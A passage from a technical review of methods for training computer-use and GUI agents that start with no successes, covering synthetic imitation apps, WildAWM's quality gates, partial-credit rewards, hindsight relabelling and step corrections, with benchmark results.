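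Training on 900 of the generated tasks raised Qwen3-VL-8B's first-attempt success on AndroidWorld from 40.5% to 50.9%. Its score on the benchmark's hard tasks went from 19.3% to 17.5%. Those figures are consistent with 11 and 10 successes in 57 attempts, so its ability on these tasks probably didn't change. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which already specialised in operating screens, rose from 19.3% to 29.8% on the hard tasks after the same procedure.

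### Building the application along with the task

Real applications are awkward to train agents on because they need logins and network connections, they respond slowly, and the developer often cannot see the data that would show whether an order went through. *GUI-Genesis*, a system from Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), replaces the real application with a small imitation. They worked with mini-apps, which other companies use to offer services such as food delivery inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

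For each task, an agent first tries the real mini-app and records its screenshots and actions. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, because it only needs to show what the screens look like and how they connect. A code-writing model from Moonshot AI's Kimi family then plans the files for a web application the size of a phone screen and writes them one at a time. The application uses a local database instead of the company's servers. It includes only what the task requires, plus some wrong options so that the right one is not the only thing to click.

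The model also writes a function that calculates the reward from the application's own data. If the task is to order a beef burger without onions, the function is

r = α × [the cart contains the burger] + (1 − α) × [the cart contains no onion]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, a burger without onions earns 1 and a burger with onions earns 0.5. But an empty cart contains no onion either, so an agent that does nothing would also earn 0.5. GRPO would then see no difference between ordering nearly the right meal and ordering nothing. Cao and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a check can give credit for something that was true at the start.

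The model then reviews its own code and writes a test script that carries out the ideal sequence of actions in a browser. The test passes only if the buttons work and the sequence triggers the reward. If it fails, the model tries again, up to five times. Of 1,118 applications, 27.4% passed on the first try and about 83% passed eventually. The team also kept the last version of each application that never passed, so that the training tasks would match those used with the real apps. Some of the practice applications may therefore have been broken.

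The trained agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 63 of 149 test tasks in the real mini-apps (42.3%), compared with 55 (36.9%) before this training. An agent that had practised in the real mini-apps, with a model judge supplying the reward, solved 61 (40.9%). The imitation apps therefore did about as well as the real ones, and the two-task difference means little. The savings in time and money are much clearer. An action took 0.42 seconds in the imitation apps, compared with 4.81 in the real ones. The researchers estimate that 12,000 practice attempts on rented phones would have cost more than $28,000, while building all the imitation apps cost $302.

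### Models can build applications they cannot yet operate

Cao and colleagues also found cases in which the code-writing model built a working application but failed to complete the task when it had to operate the application itself. They present these as case studies and don't report how often this happens.

A model can build a task that it fails to complete as an agent, because the builder starts from the answer. It specifies what each button does and which database entry counts as success, and it can do this in any order. When the same model acts as an agent, it has to find the right button in a screenshot and choose one action after another without losing track.

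The test script is the useful part for an agent with no successes because it can show that a task is possible before any agent has completed it from the screen. In principle, a developer could then collect tasks that no available agent can complete and still know that each one has a solution.

That plan has two weaknesses. A browser script can locate a button through the page's code, so a successful run does not prove that the button is visible or recognisable in a screenshot. The same model writes the application, the reward and the test, so if it misreads the task, all three may contain the same mistake.

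Nobody has yet shown that a model improves by practising in applications it built but could not operate. In the main experiment, one model built the applications and a different model was trained in them. Cao and colleagues leave this kind of self-improvement to future work.

### WildAWM: a computer with a history

A task about a single burger order needs only a few simulated screens. Office work often depends on earlier emails and files, so a simulated office computer has to contain those too. Wang and colleagues built such computers with a pipeline called WildAWM, using only open-weight models.

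The model GLM-5.2, working as a coding agent, first creates a fictional person with a job, named contacts and several multi-day plans. One such person is Lars Petersen, an audio-visual technician in Minneapolis who is installing a display wall in a sports bar. The model then plans Petersen's days one at a time, using the state of the computer after the previous day so that conversations and projects continue. For each day, it writes a program that adds that day's messages, purchases, calendar entries and files.

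The team keeps a day only if two runs of that program give identical results and all the websites and services still work. Another coding agent then compares the day with its plan. The computers have copies of 15 websites, including Amazon and Booking, with their original pictures. There are 36 invented people and 640 saved states, and each state can be the starting point for tasks.

To write a task, GLM-5.2 explores one of these states and proposes up to four ideas. A model compares them with the existing tasks and picks the one that adds the most variety. Every task must combine work on a website, typed commands, and direct calls to services such as email or chat. GLM-5.2 then writes the full instruction, a checking program, a marking guide, and a hint.

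In one of Petersen's tasks, the agent must compare surge protectors using an inventory, a parts list and a PDF. It must then put the best one in the Amazon cart, write a note, and tell a colleague which one it chose. Two of the products have identical listed specifications, and only their photographs show which has a white body and a digital display. The checking program reads the shop's database to find which product is in the cart.

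### WildAWM's five quality gates

Before accepting a task, the team collects six attempts at it, three with the hint and three without. The attempts come from a pool of 18 agents, made by running each of three open models in six harnesses. The task must then pass five tests, which the team calls gates.

**Judge consistency.** Three judges give a verdict on each attempt: the checking program, a model that reads the evidence, and an agent that inspects the computer before and after the attempt. All three must agree on all six attempts. If they disagree, GLM-5.2 revises the checking program or the marking guide.

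**Initial unsatisfaction.** The checking program must return a failure when it runs on the untouched computer.

To pass the solvability check, a task must be solved in at least one of the six attempts, and the successful attempts must have used every kind of tool the task is supposed to require.

**Task difficulty.** If all three attempts without the hint succeed, the task is too easy and goes back for revision. Two successes make it medium, and one or none makes it hard.

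In the counterfactual probe, the team tells the inspecting agent that an independent audit reached the opposite verdict and asks it to look again. The task fails if the agent changes its verdict. The team uses this probe because language models tend to agree with what people tell them, and the judges' comments help shape the checking program.

The gates cover four of the five properties of a usable task, and the comparison with existing tasks covers the fifth, variety. Two of the gates test the checking, which suggests that the team expected most trouble there. Judge consistency is a weaker safeguard than three independent verdicts would be, because GLM-5.2 wrote the checking program and also acted as both judges. If it made the same mistake about a task each time, the verdicts would still agree. However, the team also compared the finished checkers with agents built on three different models,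 and the checkers matched the agents' majority verdict on 95 of 100 attempts.

About 53% of candidate tasks passed the checks, leaving 341, of which 273 were hard and 68 medium. Attempts succeeded 21.3% of the time without a hint and 45.6% with one. GLM-5.2 needed about 80 calls to complete a typical task. More than half of the tasks belong to the first six invented people, because the team developed the pipeline on them.

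The difficulty gate measures how hard tasks are for the models in the pool, not for the agent that will practise on them. On 33 held-out tasks, the smaller of the team's two base models, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded once in 264 attempts (0.38%), and the larger, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Most groups of attempts would have contained no successes, so the team could not start directly with reinforcement learning.

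### Training on the WildAWM tasks

The team began with a warm start on 100 of the tasks. GLM-5.2 attempted each one four times, and the two Qwen models imitated at most one successful trajectory per task. The models then practised on another 208 tasks with GRPO. The reward for a readable attempt was

r = min{1, V + 0.1 × (requirements met ÷ all requirements)}

where V is 1 if the attempt met every requirement and 0 otherwise. An attempt that failed but met half the requirements earned 0.05, so GRPO could learn from some groups without a success. An attempt that broke off because of an unreadable action received −1.

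When every attempt in a group earned the same reward, the team ran more attempts at the task, up to three times the normal number, and then chose a group that included both better and worse attempts. Without the partial credit, the larger model's average on the outside benchmarks would have been 51.17 instead of 53.42.

The table shows scores before and after training for eight benchmarks, none of which was used in training. Some scores are success rates and others give partial credit. The team used samples of three benchmarks: WebArena, OSWorld-Verified (99 tasks) and CUA-Gym, a large collection of generated computer tasks.

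| Benchmark | What it tests | 4B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 26.39 → 45.65 | 69.60 → 80.77 |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 30.09 → 39.82 | 53.54 → 67.26 |
| QwenClawBench | Requests to a personal assistant | 44.06 → 48.37 | 57.86 → 61.44 |
| ClawEval | Work across several services | 26.67 → 36.67 | 38.00 → 54.67 |
| CUA-Gym | Generated computer tasks | 21.39 → 37.35 | 53.73 → 65.95 |
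| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks | 18.18 → 22.48 | 33.16 → 49.22 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop workflows | 0.87 → 1.03 | 13.22 → 21.73 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | 7.00 → 8.96 | 23.57 → 26.31 |
| Average | | 21.83 → 30.04 | 42.84 → 53.42 |

Every score rose, and the tests are varied enough that the models must have learned something general, though probably not how to use a screen. The agents could also type commands and call services directly, and after training, the larger model's use of graphical tools fell from 16.3% to 1.6% of its tool calls. An agent with only a mouse and keyboard would probably not gain as much.

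Imitation raised the larger model's score on the 33 generated test tasks from 5.7% to 37.3%, close to GLM-5.2's 37.9%. Reinforcement learning did not raise it further, leaving it at 36.0%. It did help on the outside benchmarks, where the number of tasks gained over the base model, minus those lost, rose from 93 to 129.

### What the gates and the warm start contributed

To find out which gates mattered, Wang and colleagues removed one gate at a time, generated demonstrations without it, and trained the 4B model on them by imitation alone. They averaged the model's scores on Online-Mind2Web, QwenClawBench, OSWorld-Verified and their own 33 tasks. Their own tasks had passed all the gates and may therefore favour the full method, so the table also gives the average of the other three tests.

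| Demonstrations | All four tests | Three outside tests | The team's own 33 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.25 | 29.5 | 0.38 |
| All gates | 31.86 | 35.3 | 21.59 |
| Without task solvability | 29.26 | 33.7 | 15.91 |
| Without the counterfactual probe | 27.91 | 32.7 | 13.64 |
| Without task difficulty | 26.37 | 32.6 | 7.58 |
| Without initial unsatisfaction | 24.08 | 31.1 | 3.05 |
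| Without judge consistency | 22.56 | 28.8 | 3.79 |

Removing judge consistency lowered the four-test average from 31.86 to 22.56 and eliminated nearly all the benefit of training. On the three outside tests, the model did slightly worse than before training. This is probably because a faulty checker accepts failed attempts as demonstrations, which the model then imitates.

The solvability gate made the least difference, but imitation learning is a poor test of it because impossible tasks produce no successful trajectories and so are left out of the demonstrations even without the gate. In reinforcement learning, these tasks would stay in the training set and use up attempts.

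The smaller differences may be noise. On OSWorld-Verified, where each of the 99 tasks is worth about one point, the model trained with all the gates scored 17.17, a point below the base model. The one trained without the counterfactual probe scored 24.09.

Training the 35B model without the warm start lowered its average on the eight outside benchmarks from 53.42 to 48.11, the largest drop from removing any part of the training recipe. The lower score is still more than five points above the base model's, so reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts produced about half of the total gain.

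Training the model to imitate its own successful trajectories also helped. On the outside tasks that all the versions attempted, this raised the pass rate from the base model's 38.7% to 44.6%, while imitating GLM-5.2's trajectories raised it to 46.2%. But this model already succeeded about once in 18 attempts on the generated tasks, compared with once in 264 for the 4B model. The team did not report results for training the 4B model without a teacher.

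### The results near zero

The gains almost disappear on the hardest tasks. Wang and colleagues divided the outside tasks into four equal groups by how many frontier models solved them. In the two middle groups, the trained 35B model scored about 20 and 12 points higher than its base model. In the hardest group, the chart shows a gain of 0.3 points, and the researchers report no clear improvement. Most tasks in this group come from OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. The base model and its trained versions each solved between four and seven of the group's tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 18.

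The way the training tasks were chosen may be part of the explanation. The solvability gate rejects any task that all six attempts fail, so tasks too hard for the models in the pool rarely get in. The warm start then teaches the Qwen models to work as GLM-5.2 does. WildAWM removes the need for people to write tasks, but it still relies on models that can already do them, so the agent does not learn from its own experience alone.

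Having a capable teacher also did little for the 4B model. The teacher, GLM-5.2, had a partial score of 45.00 on OSWorld 2.0. After imitating it and practising on the generated tasks, the 4B model improved only from 0.87 to 1.03. The 35B model, with the same teacher and tasks, improved from 13.22 to 21.73. Because the two models differ in both size and starting score, the comparison cannot show which difference limited the 4B model's improvement.

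## Where the training signal comes from when the agent never succeeds

When every attempt at a task fails, developers can't use the final reward to tell which actions to encourage. Researchers instead use four other sources of training signal: successes on easier tasks, credit for completing part of a task, new instructions that match what a failed attempt did achieve, and corrections to the step where an attempt went wrong.

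Developers often call such training self-improvement. The supervision is entirely self-generated only if the agent's own model wrote the tasks, produced the actions and judged the results.

Training without human supervision is not enough to meet that standard. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trained small GUI agents this way, but GPT-4o wrote the tasks, carried them out and scored the results. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model explore websites and then write instructions to match what it had done. In the main run, a model with 70 billion parameters did this and one with eight billion learned from it. In a smaller run, the eight-billion-parameter model did everything.

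*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained desktop agents largely on the agents' own attempts. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with robots. The other experiments in the table use text problems with no screen. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOAR, in which a model writes its own mathematics exercises. Prakash and Buvanesh used graph search problems, and Sun and colleagues' invented-language puzzles are from the DELTA benchmark.

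| System | Who wrote the tasks | Who produced the actions | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, after a rule-based program had clicked through the interface | GPT-4o |
| NNetNav, main run | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| NNetNav, small run | The agent's own model | The agent's own model | The agent's own model |
| Learning from Hindsight | The researchers, then a large Qwen model | The robot's own model | A simulator or a person, then the Qwen model |
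| SEAgent | Qwen2.5-72B | The agent | A small model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts |
| EvoCUA | A general vision-language model | Other models at first, then mostly the agent | Checking programs |
| Graph search | A program | The model | A program with the right answers |
| DELTA | A program | The model | Test cases |
| SOAR | A copy of the model | The model | The copy's answers for practice, known answers for the hard problems |

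Only NNetNav's small run keeps all three jobs inside one model. SOAR comes close, but it needs correct answers to the hard problems.

### Success on easier tasks

An agent can get its first success on a target task by practicing on easier tasks that need the same actions. After that, it can learn from the target task directly.

Prakash and Buvanesh ran the clearest controlled test, using a graph search task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, with ten branches of ten nodes. Its success rate stayed at zero under all four training methods. They then kept the simplest method and changed only the training data, adding an equal number of smaller graphs. The result depended on which smaller graphs they added.

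| Smaller graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the large graphs? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes | Reached about 85% on the large graphs |
| Two branches of five nodes | No | Often explored only two branches before answering |
| Five branches of two nodes | No | Looked the answer up in the list of connections and never backtracked |
| All three kinds | Yes | Learned every size in the mixture |

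In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The easy graphs were so simple that the model could solve them with a shortcut that didn't work on the large ones. The five-by-five graphs required a proper search. A model trained only on these solved about 65% of the large graphs, so most of the skill carried over.

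It is hard to predict which easier tasks will have this effect. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in everything available, which worked here even though two of the three kinds did not help on their own. The model still needs some success on the easier tasks.

They also gave the learner credit for individual steps, estimated with helper models that could already solve most of the large graphs. Between 50% and 60% of the steps received non-zero credit, but the learner still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the learner. Non-zero rewards are therefore not enough if they favour the wrong behaviour.

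### SOAR: a model that writes its own exercises

Prakash and Buvanesh could generate graphs of any size, but most subjects have no such dial. SOAR asks a model to invent the easier tasks for itself. Sundaram and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B and two collections of competition mathematics, MATH and HARP. They sampled 128 answers to each problem, kept the problems with no correct answer, and set half of those aside for testing. Training then repeats a cycle:

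1. A copy of the model, the teacher, writes sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. Another copy, the student, trains on each set for ten updates.
3. The student attempts a sample of 64 hard problems from the training half, for which the researchers have the correct answers.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the student's accuracy on those problems after the ten updates, minus its accuracy before them.
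5. The student normally returns to its starting state. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point.

SOAR therefore rewards the teacher for verified progress on the hard problems, not for writing questions that look useful. This verification is the part of SOAR that comes from outside the model.

After training on the hard problems alone, the model solved 9.6% of the MATH test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best questions raised that by 9.3 points on MATH and raised the HARP score by 4.2 points. Using four times as many attempts per problem, without the questions, raised the MATH score by only 2.8 points. The teacher's MATH questions gave about three quarters of the benefit of the full human-made training set of 6,750 problems.

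Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that only 32.8% of the teacher's questions had a fully correct answer. The student was therefore mostly practising towards wrong answers, but the practice still helped, probably because correct answers still decided which sets of questions earned the teacher a reward. When the researchers rewarded teachers simply for moderately difficult questions, 55% of the answers were correct, but the questions covered far fewer ideas. One of the three teachers trained this way had students who made little or no progress.

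SOAR's model could solve some of the hard problems before training. It had failed each of them 128 times, but it solved some when the researchers sampled it again. The teacher's reward depends on such successes, because if no student ever solves a hard problem, every set of questions earns zero.

A version of SOAR for GUI agents would have to train an agent on each candidate set of tasks, run it on the target tasks, and check the results reliably. Sundaram and colleagues say SOAR's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, even in mathematics, where checking an answer doesn't require a virtual machine.

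### Partial credit, and 450 updates with almost no success

Partial credit gives failed attempts different rewards, so GRPO can compare them. In DELTA, each puzzle asks for a small program that sorts strings of colours, for example by accepting only those that contain green, green, red, blue, blue. Several test cases check the program, and the partial reward is

r = test cases passed ÷ all test cases

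A program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, so one that passes three out of ten earns 0.3 and one that passes six earns 0.6, although both fail the puzzle. Sun and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter model on this reward for about 100 updates. The partial scores rose and then levelled off, but the model still passed all the tests less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The team then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 more updates, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then jumped, and by the end of training the model solved nearly every problem. Partial credit had apparently trained the model enough that it occasionally produced complete solutions, which the strict reward could then reinforce.

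A developer watching the success rate would have had little reason to keep training through the 450 updates when it stayed flat. At the team's standard setting of 768 attempts per update, those updates come to about 346,000 attempts, which would cost over $800,000 at the price Cao and colleagues estimated for rented phones. Cheap simulated applications would make such a long wait more affordable.

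The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, where the partial score rose a little but the model never passed every test. The team also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other families. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, which also depends on finding patterns, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. As with the star graphs, whether the easier task helped depended on what it made the model do.

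GUI tasks rarely come with ready-made tests, and a hand-written formula for partial credit can reward the wrong thing, as with the empty cart in the burger example. WildAWM reduces that risk by giving a reward below 0.1 to any attempt that misses a requirement.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

Hindsight relabelling keeps the actions of a failed attempt and replaces the instruction with one that those actions did carry out. In the budget task, for example, the agent has to put the total of column B into cell B14 and save the file. This time it enters the correct formula and presses Ctrl+S, but clicks Cancel in the dialog about the Excel format and declares the task finished. The file on disk is unchanged, so the reward is 0.

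A model then looks through the screenshots and proposes a new instruction. Several are possible, and some would do harm.

| Proposed instruction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the total of column B into B14 and save the file | Reject | The agent cancelled the save |
| Work out the company's costs for the year in B14 | Reject | No screenshot shows that column B holds a year's costs |
| Start saving the file, then cancel | Reject | The description is accurate, but the agent did this by mistake and nobody would ask for it |
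| Put the total of column B into B14 | Accept | The screenshots show the formula and the correct total |

*AgentHER* (2026), a relabelling method for language-model agents, formalises this test. It counts a new goal as valid only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two independent model judges are each sufficiently confident that the attempt achieves it.

The developer also has to edit the attempt. The new instruction doesn't mention saving, so the demonstration should stop once the formula is in the cell. If the agent wrote "now I will save the file, as requested" in its reasoning, the developer has to remove that too. This leaves a short, correct demonstration of opening a spreadsheet and entering a total.

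The developer can use the relabelled attempt directly for imitation training. For GRPO, the developer has to score the whole group against the new instruction. Suppose eight attempts at the original task all failed, but five of them entered the total correctly. Every advantage is 0 under the old instruction, but under the new one the five get a positive advantage and the other three a negative one. The agent has still never saved the file, but training can now make it better at all the steps before that.

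### OS-Genesis and NNetNav

OS-Genesis and NNetNav brought labelling after the fact to GUI agents in 2024. OS-Genesis applies it to single actions. A simple program clicks through an app and records the screen before and after each click, with GPT-4o filling in any text fields. GPT-4o then describes the click, for example as opening a drop-down menu, and invents a larger task that might include it, such as configuring the app's settings. A single click doesn't complete the larger task, so GPT-4o then attempts it from the beginning. GPT-4o scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and higher-scoring attempts appear more often in training.

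InternVL2-4B, a small model with no GUI training, solved none of the AndroidWorld tasks at first and 15.2% after imitating 1,000 GPT-4o trajectories for tasks based on observed clicks. It reached only 4.0% with the same number of trajectories for tasks that GPT-4o had made up from opening screens and examples. The agent's initial success rate of zero had little to do with the improvement, because GPT-4o supplied every successful action. On WebArena, the same model went from 0% to 7.9%. OS-Genesis notes that the model could hardly produce correctly formatted output before training, so some of that gain may come from learning the format.

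NNetNav relabels whole stretches of behaviour as a model explores a website for up to 40 steps, playing a plausible kind of user. After every four steps, the same model writes an instruction that fits all its actions so far and judges whether they fulfil it. If they do, the instruction and actions become a demonstration and exploration continues; otherwise, the episode ends. This rule is based on the idea that the first part of a sensible long task is usually a sensible short task. It ended more than 60% of the WebArena episodes by step 16.

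The explorer was not following the new instruction, so some of its actions may be poor ways to carry it out. NNetNav therefore shows the model each recorded screen with the new instruction and has it choose a new action. In a small comparison with GPT-4o mini as the explorer, agents trained on the relabelled explorations solved 7.2% of WebArena tasks, while agents trained on new attempts at the same instructions solved 6.0%. This lead is small, but it was larger on eight MiniWoB exercises (48% against 36%).

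The eight-billion-parameter agent improved from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena when the 70-billion-parameter model explored, and from 1.0% to 5.3% when the agent's own model did everything. The agent reads a page's text and structure instead of a screenshot, so neither result covers the problem of finding things on a screen.

### Learning from Hindsight: a test with robots

The best evidence that relabelling can end a run of failures comes from robotics. Xu and colleagues start with a robot model already trained on demonstrations of some tasks, then use GRPO to train it on a new task. When a group of eight attempts goes badly, a large Qwen model receives the video of one failure and a list of the objects in the scene. It writes an instruction that fits what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object. It then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving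 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the result is unclear.

The robot chose its actions under one instruction and now learns from them under another. An exact correction for this compares how probable each action is under the two instructions and multiplies the results over all the steps so far. Over a long attempt, the product becomes useless, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step:

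ratio = π(action | image, new instruction) ÷ π_old(action | image, old instruction)

Here π is the probability the model gives the action, and π_old is the same probability before the update. The median ratio was 0.94. This correction is slightly biased, but it keeps training stable.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot never closed a microwave before this training, and ordinary GRPO left its success rate at zero. With relabelling, it succeeded 60% of the time by update 60 and eventually 94%. Relabelling had given its failed attempts labels such as putting the mug inside the microwave or pulling the door open, which involve the same objects.

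To test whether the labels mattered, the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and left the actions and rewards unchanged. The success rate was 0%, compared with 94% without shuffling. On other tasks, training with random rewards also brought little improvement. Varied rewards within a group are of little use to the agent unless the labels are true.

A real robot arm was trained to put a green container in a bowl, with a person judging each attempt. Its success rate rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Since GRPO also learned something, the robot must have succeeded occasionally during training, so its true initial success rate was low rather than zero. The microwave task is stronger evidence that an agent can learn when it starts with no successes, because GRPO made no progress on it.

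Training used the relabelled tasks alongside the original reward, which still identified real successes once they began. Xu and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, which imitates relabelled attempts, to one set of tasks. It reached 1.5% success after 20 updates, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. The methods differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that imitation caused the low success rate, but it is a reason not to rely on relabelled demonstrations alone.

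### What relabelling cannot teach

Relabelling changes the instruction but not the actions, so it cannot provide examples of an action the agent never takes. If the agent always clicks Cancel in the spreadsheet example, no new instruction will turn its attempts into a demonstration of saving.

Relabelling also helps little when the agent keeps making the same mistake. Under ordinary GRPO, the robot in the microwave task repeatedly approached the same mug in much the same way, and a hundred such attempts yield roughly one new instruction. Xu and colleagues found that relabelling helped most when the failures were varied and a viewer could make sense of them.

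Some tasks require a choice based on reasoning that the agent's actions don't show. If an agent buys a surge protector at random, a truthful label can name the product, but it can describe the product as the best in stock only if the agent looked at the others. Even then, the attempt contains no reasoning that led to the choice.

NNetNav's self-training run shows the limits in practice. Most of the improvement came from the shopping site, where the agent's success rate rose from 3.8% to 15.4%. On the map site, it rose from zero to 7.1%. On the other three sites, a forum, a code-hosting site and a tool for managing web content, it stayed at zero. The same small model could learn those three sites, because it reached between 11.5% and 26.3% on them when trained on the larger model's explorations. Its own exploration had produced only 302 demonstrations, against 4,695 from the larger model,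 so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the quality of the demonstrations and how much from their number.

Unfamiliar software makes relabelling harder still. SEAgent adapted NNetNav's way of writing tasks to desktop programs and compared it with its own, which builds up a written guide to each program. With Qwen2.5-72B writing the tasks, the two did about equally well on the code editor VS Code. On Celestia, an astronomy program, agents trained on the NNetNav-style tasks scored 0% and those trained on SEAgent's scored 9.1%, which is consistent with success on only three of 33 tasks. The paper attributes the gap to relabelling, which it says tends to produce many similar tasks and so misses much of what an unfamiliar program can do.

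### Correcting the step that went wrong

A correction can supply the action that relabelling can't. EvoCUA pairs a failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task, then looks for the first step where the two attempts are in the same situation but take different actions. In the spreadsheet example, that step is the dialog, where the successful attempt keeps the Excel format and the failed one clicks Cancel.

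Training on that step makes the agent more likely to choose the correct click over Cancel at the dialog. It also makes the agent more likely, on the screen that follows the mistake, to notice the unsaved file and plan a remedy instead of carrying on.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, compares a preferred response w with a rejected response l at the same step:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])

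Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference version assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss uses no reward for finishing the task, so it works even if the agent has failed every attempt.

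If the agent has no success on the task or a similar one, EvoCUA has a general model write the preferred response. EvoCUA also restores the machine to its state just before an error and samples more varied responses until one leads to success, which again requires the agent to get it right sometimes.

EvoCUA-32B solved 56.7% of OSWorld-Verified, but its base model already solved 41.0%, and it also had a warm start of about 1,000 trajectories made with other models. The result is evidence that learning from failures can improve a working agent, but not that corrections can train an agent that starts with no successes.

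SEAgent does without a successful attempt for comparison. A judge model reads the whole trajectory and marks the first wrong step. Training treats the steps before it as correct, even though the task failed. For each of those steps, the agent produces several new responses, and each earns

r = [same type of action] + closeness to the original action

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a click, closeness depends on the distance between the two positions. A separate penalty makes the wrong step less probable. In the spreadsheet example, the agent would get better at entering the formula and less inclined to click Cancel, but nothing would show it which button to click instead.

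### SEAgent on unfamiliar software

SEAgent first trained UI-TARS-7B on five OSWorld applications, including VS Code and the image editor GIMP. The agent's average success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. SEAgent then tried a newer version of the agent, UI-TARS-1.5, on unfamiliar scientific programs.

| Program | Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrassGIS | Maps and geographic data | 0.0% | 10.6% |
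| Celestia | Astronomy | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| KAlgebra | Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| ChimeraX | Molecular structures | 12.4% | 23.5% |

Among these GUI experiments, GrassGIS comes closest to an agent that starts with no successes and learns from its own attempts. The agent produced all the actions itself, without demonstrations from a stronger agent. However, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the practice tasks, and the agent depended on the judge's labels for which of its steps were right.

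The judge began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The team collected attempts at 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld and had GPT-4o assess them step by step. They kept the 860 assessments whose verdict agreed with OSWorld's checking programs and trained the small model on those. The judge's training therefore depended on a stronger model and on checks that the benchmark's developers had written, even though none of its training examples came from the programs in the table.

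GRPO raised the agent's success rate on VS Code from 13.0% to 34.8% with the trained judge, but lowered it to 11.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an untrained judge ten times the size.

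## Which ways of using an interface carry over to new tasks

An agent that scores higher after practice may have learned something it can use in any program, or only the position of one button in one dialog. An interaction strategy is a way of using an interface that applies to more than one task, such as testing what a control does before committing to an action. If an agent fails every target task, its developer has to hope that practice on other tasks will teach it strategies, because the target tasks will require different clicks.

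Scores can also rise because the agent has memorised a route, clicks more accurately or writes its actions in the right format. A memorised route is a fixed sequence of actions that works only if the screens are the same as in training. The table shows how each kind of improvement might appear in the budget task and how a developer could recognise it.

| What improved | In the budget task | How to recognise it |
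|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | The agent clicks where the button for keeping the Excel format always appears | Move the button, and the improvement disappears |
| Clicking accuracy | The agent hits B14 instead of B13 | Let a person click on whatever the untrained agent names, and it catches up |
| Action format | The harness can read every response | Correct the syntax of the untrained agent's responses, and it catches up |
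| Interaction strategy | The agent checks that the save worked before it declares the task finished | Give it an unfamiliar program, and it still checks |

### Grades of transfer

How far a skill carries over depends on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use AndroidWorld tasks to separate three grades of difference. Studies that use synthetic software add a fourth. Each AndroidWorld task comes from a template, which is a sentence with blanks for details such as a contact's name and phone number. Filling in the blanks gives one instance of the task.

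- **New instance:** the agent has practised adding one contact and has to add another.
- **New template:** the agent has practised adding songs to a queue and has to create a playlist in the same app.
- **New application:** the agent has never practised in the app at all.
- **Synthetic to real:** the agent has practised in an imitation and has to use the real software.

Success on a new instance of a task is weak evidence that an agent has learned a strategy, because it can often succeed by repeating a memorised route and typing in a different name. Success in a new application is much stronger evidence. How hard it is to move from synthetic to real software depends on what else changes. An agent that practised in a close copy of GitHub already knows roughly where things are on the real site, while one that practised on random screens does not.

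### LatentGUIWorld: controls with hidden settings

*Learn from Move* is the most direct attempt to teach a strategy. In it, Lu and colleagues built LatentGUIWorld, a benchmark of six short tasks in three pairs, including the dragging task in which the mouse response changes.

In Drag, the agent has to fit a coloured shape into the matching outline. In the ordinary version, the pointer moves freely and the shape follows it exactly. In the egocentric version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen and the view moves instead, as in a first-person video game. How far the shape moves depends on a hidden number called the gain:

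object movement = gain × mouse movement

The gain is fixed within an episode and lies between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.5. The agent can't tell from the first screenshot which gain applies. Suppose it is holding a square that has to go 300 pixels to the right, and it moves the mouse 300 pixels. With a gain of 0.6, the square travels 180 pixels and stops 120 short. The agent can divide 180 by 300 to find the gain, then divide the remaining 120 by 0.6 to find that it must move the mouse another 200 pixels. With a gain of 1.25, the same first move carries the square 75 pixels too far, and the agent has to move the mouse back 60 pixels.

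An agent can also succeed without working out the gain if it moves the mouse by the remaining distance each turn. With a gain of 0.6, the gap would shrink from 300 pixels to 120, then 48, 19 and 8. This is slower but fits within the 12-turn limit. Success therefore shows that an agent reacts to what it sees, but not that it has estimated the gain.

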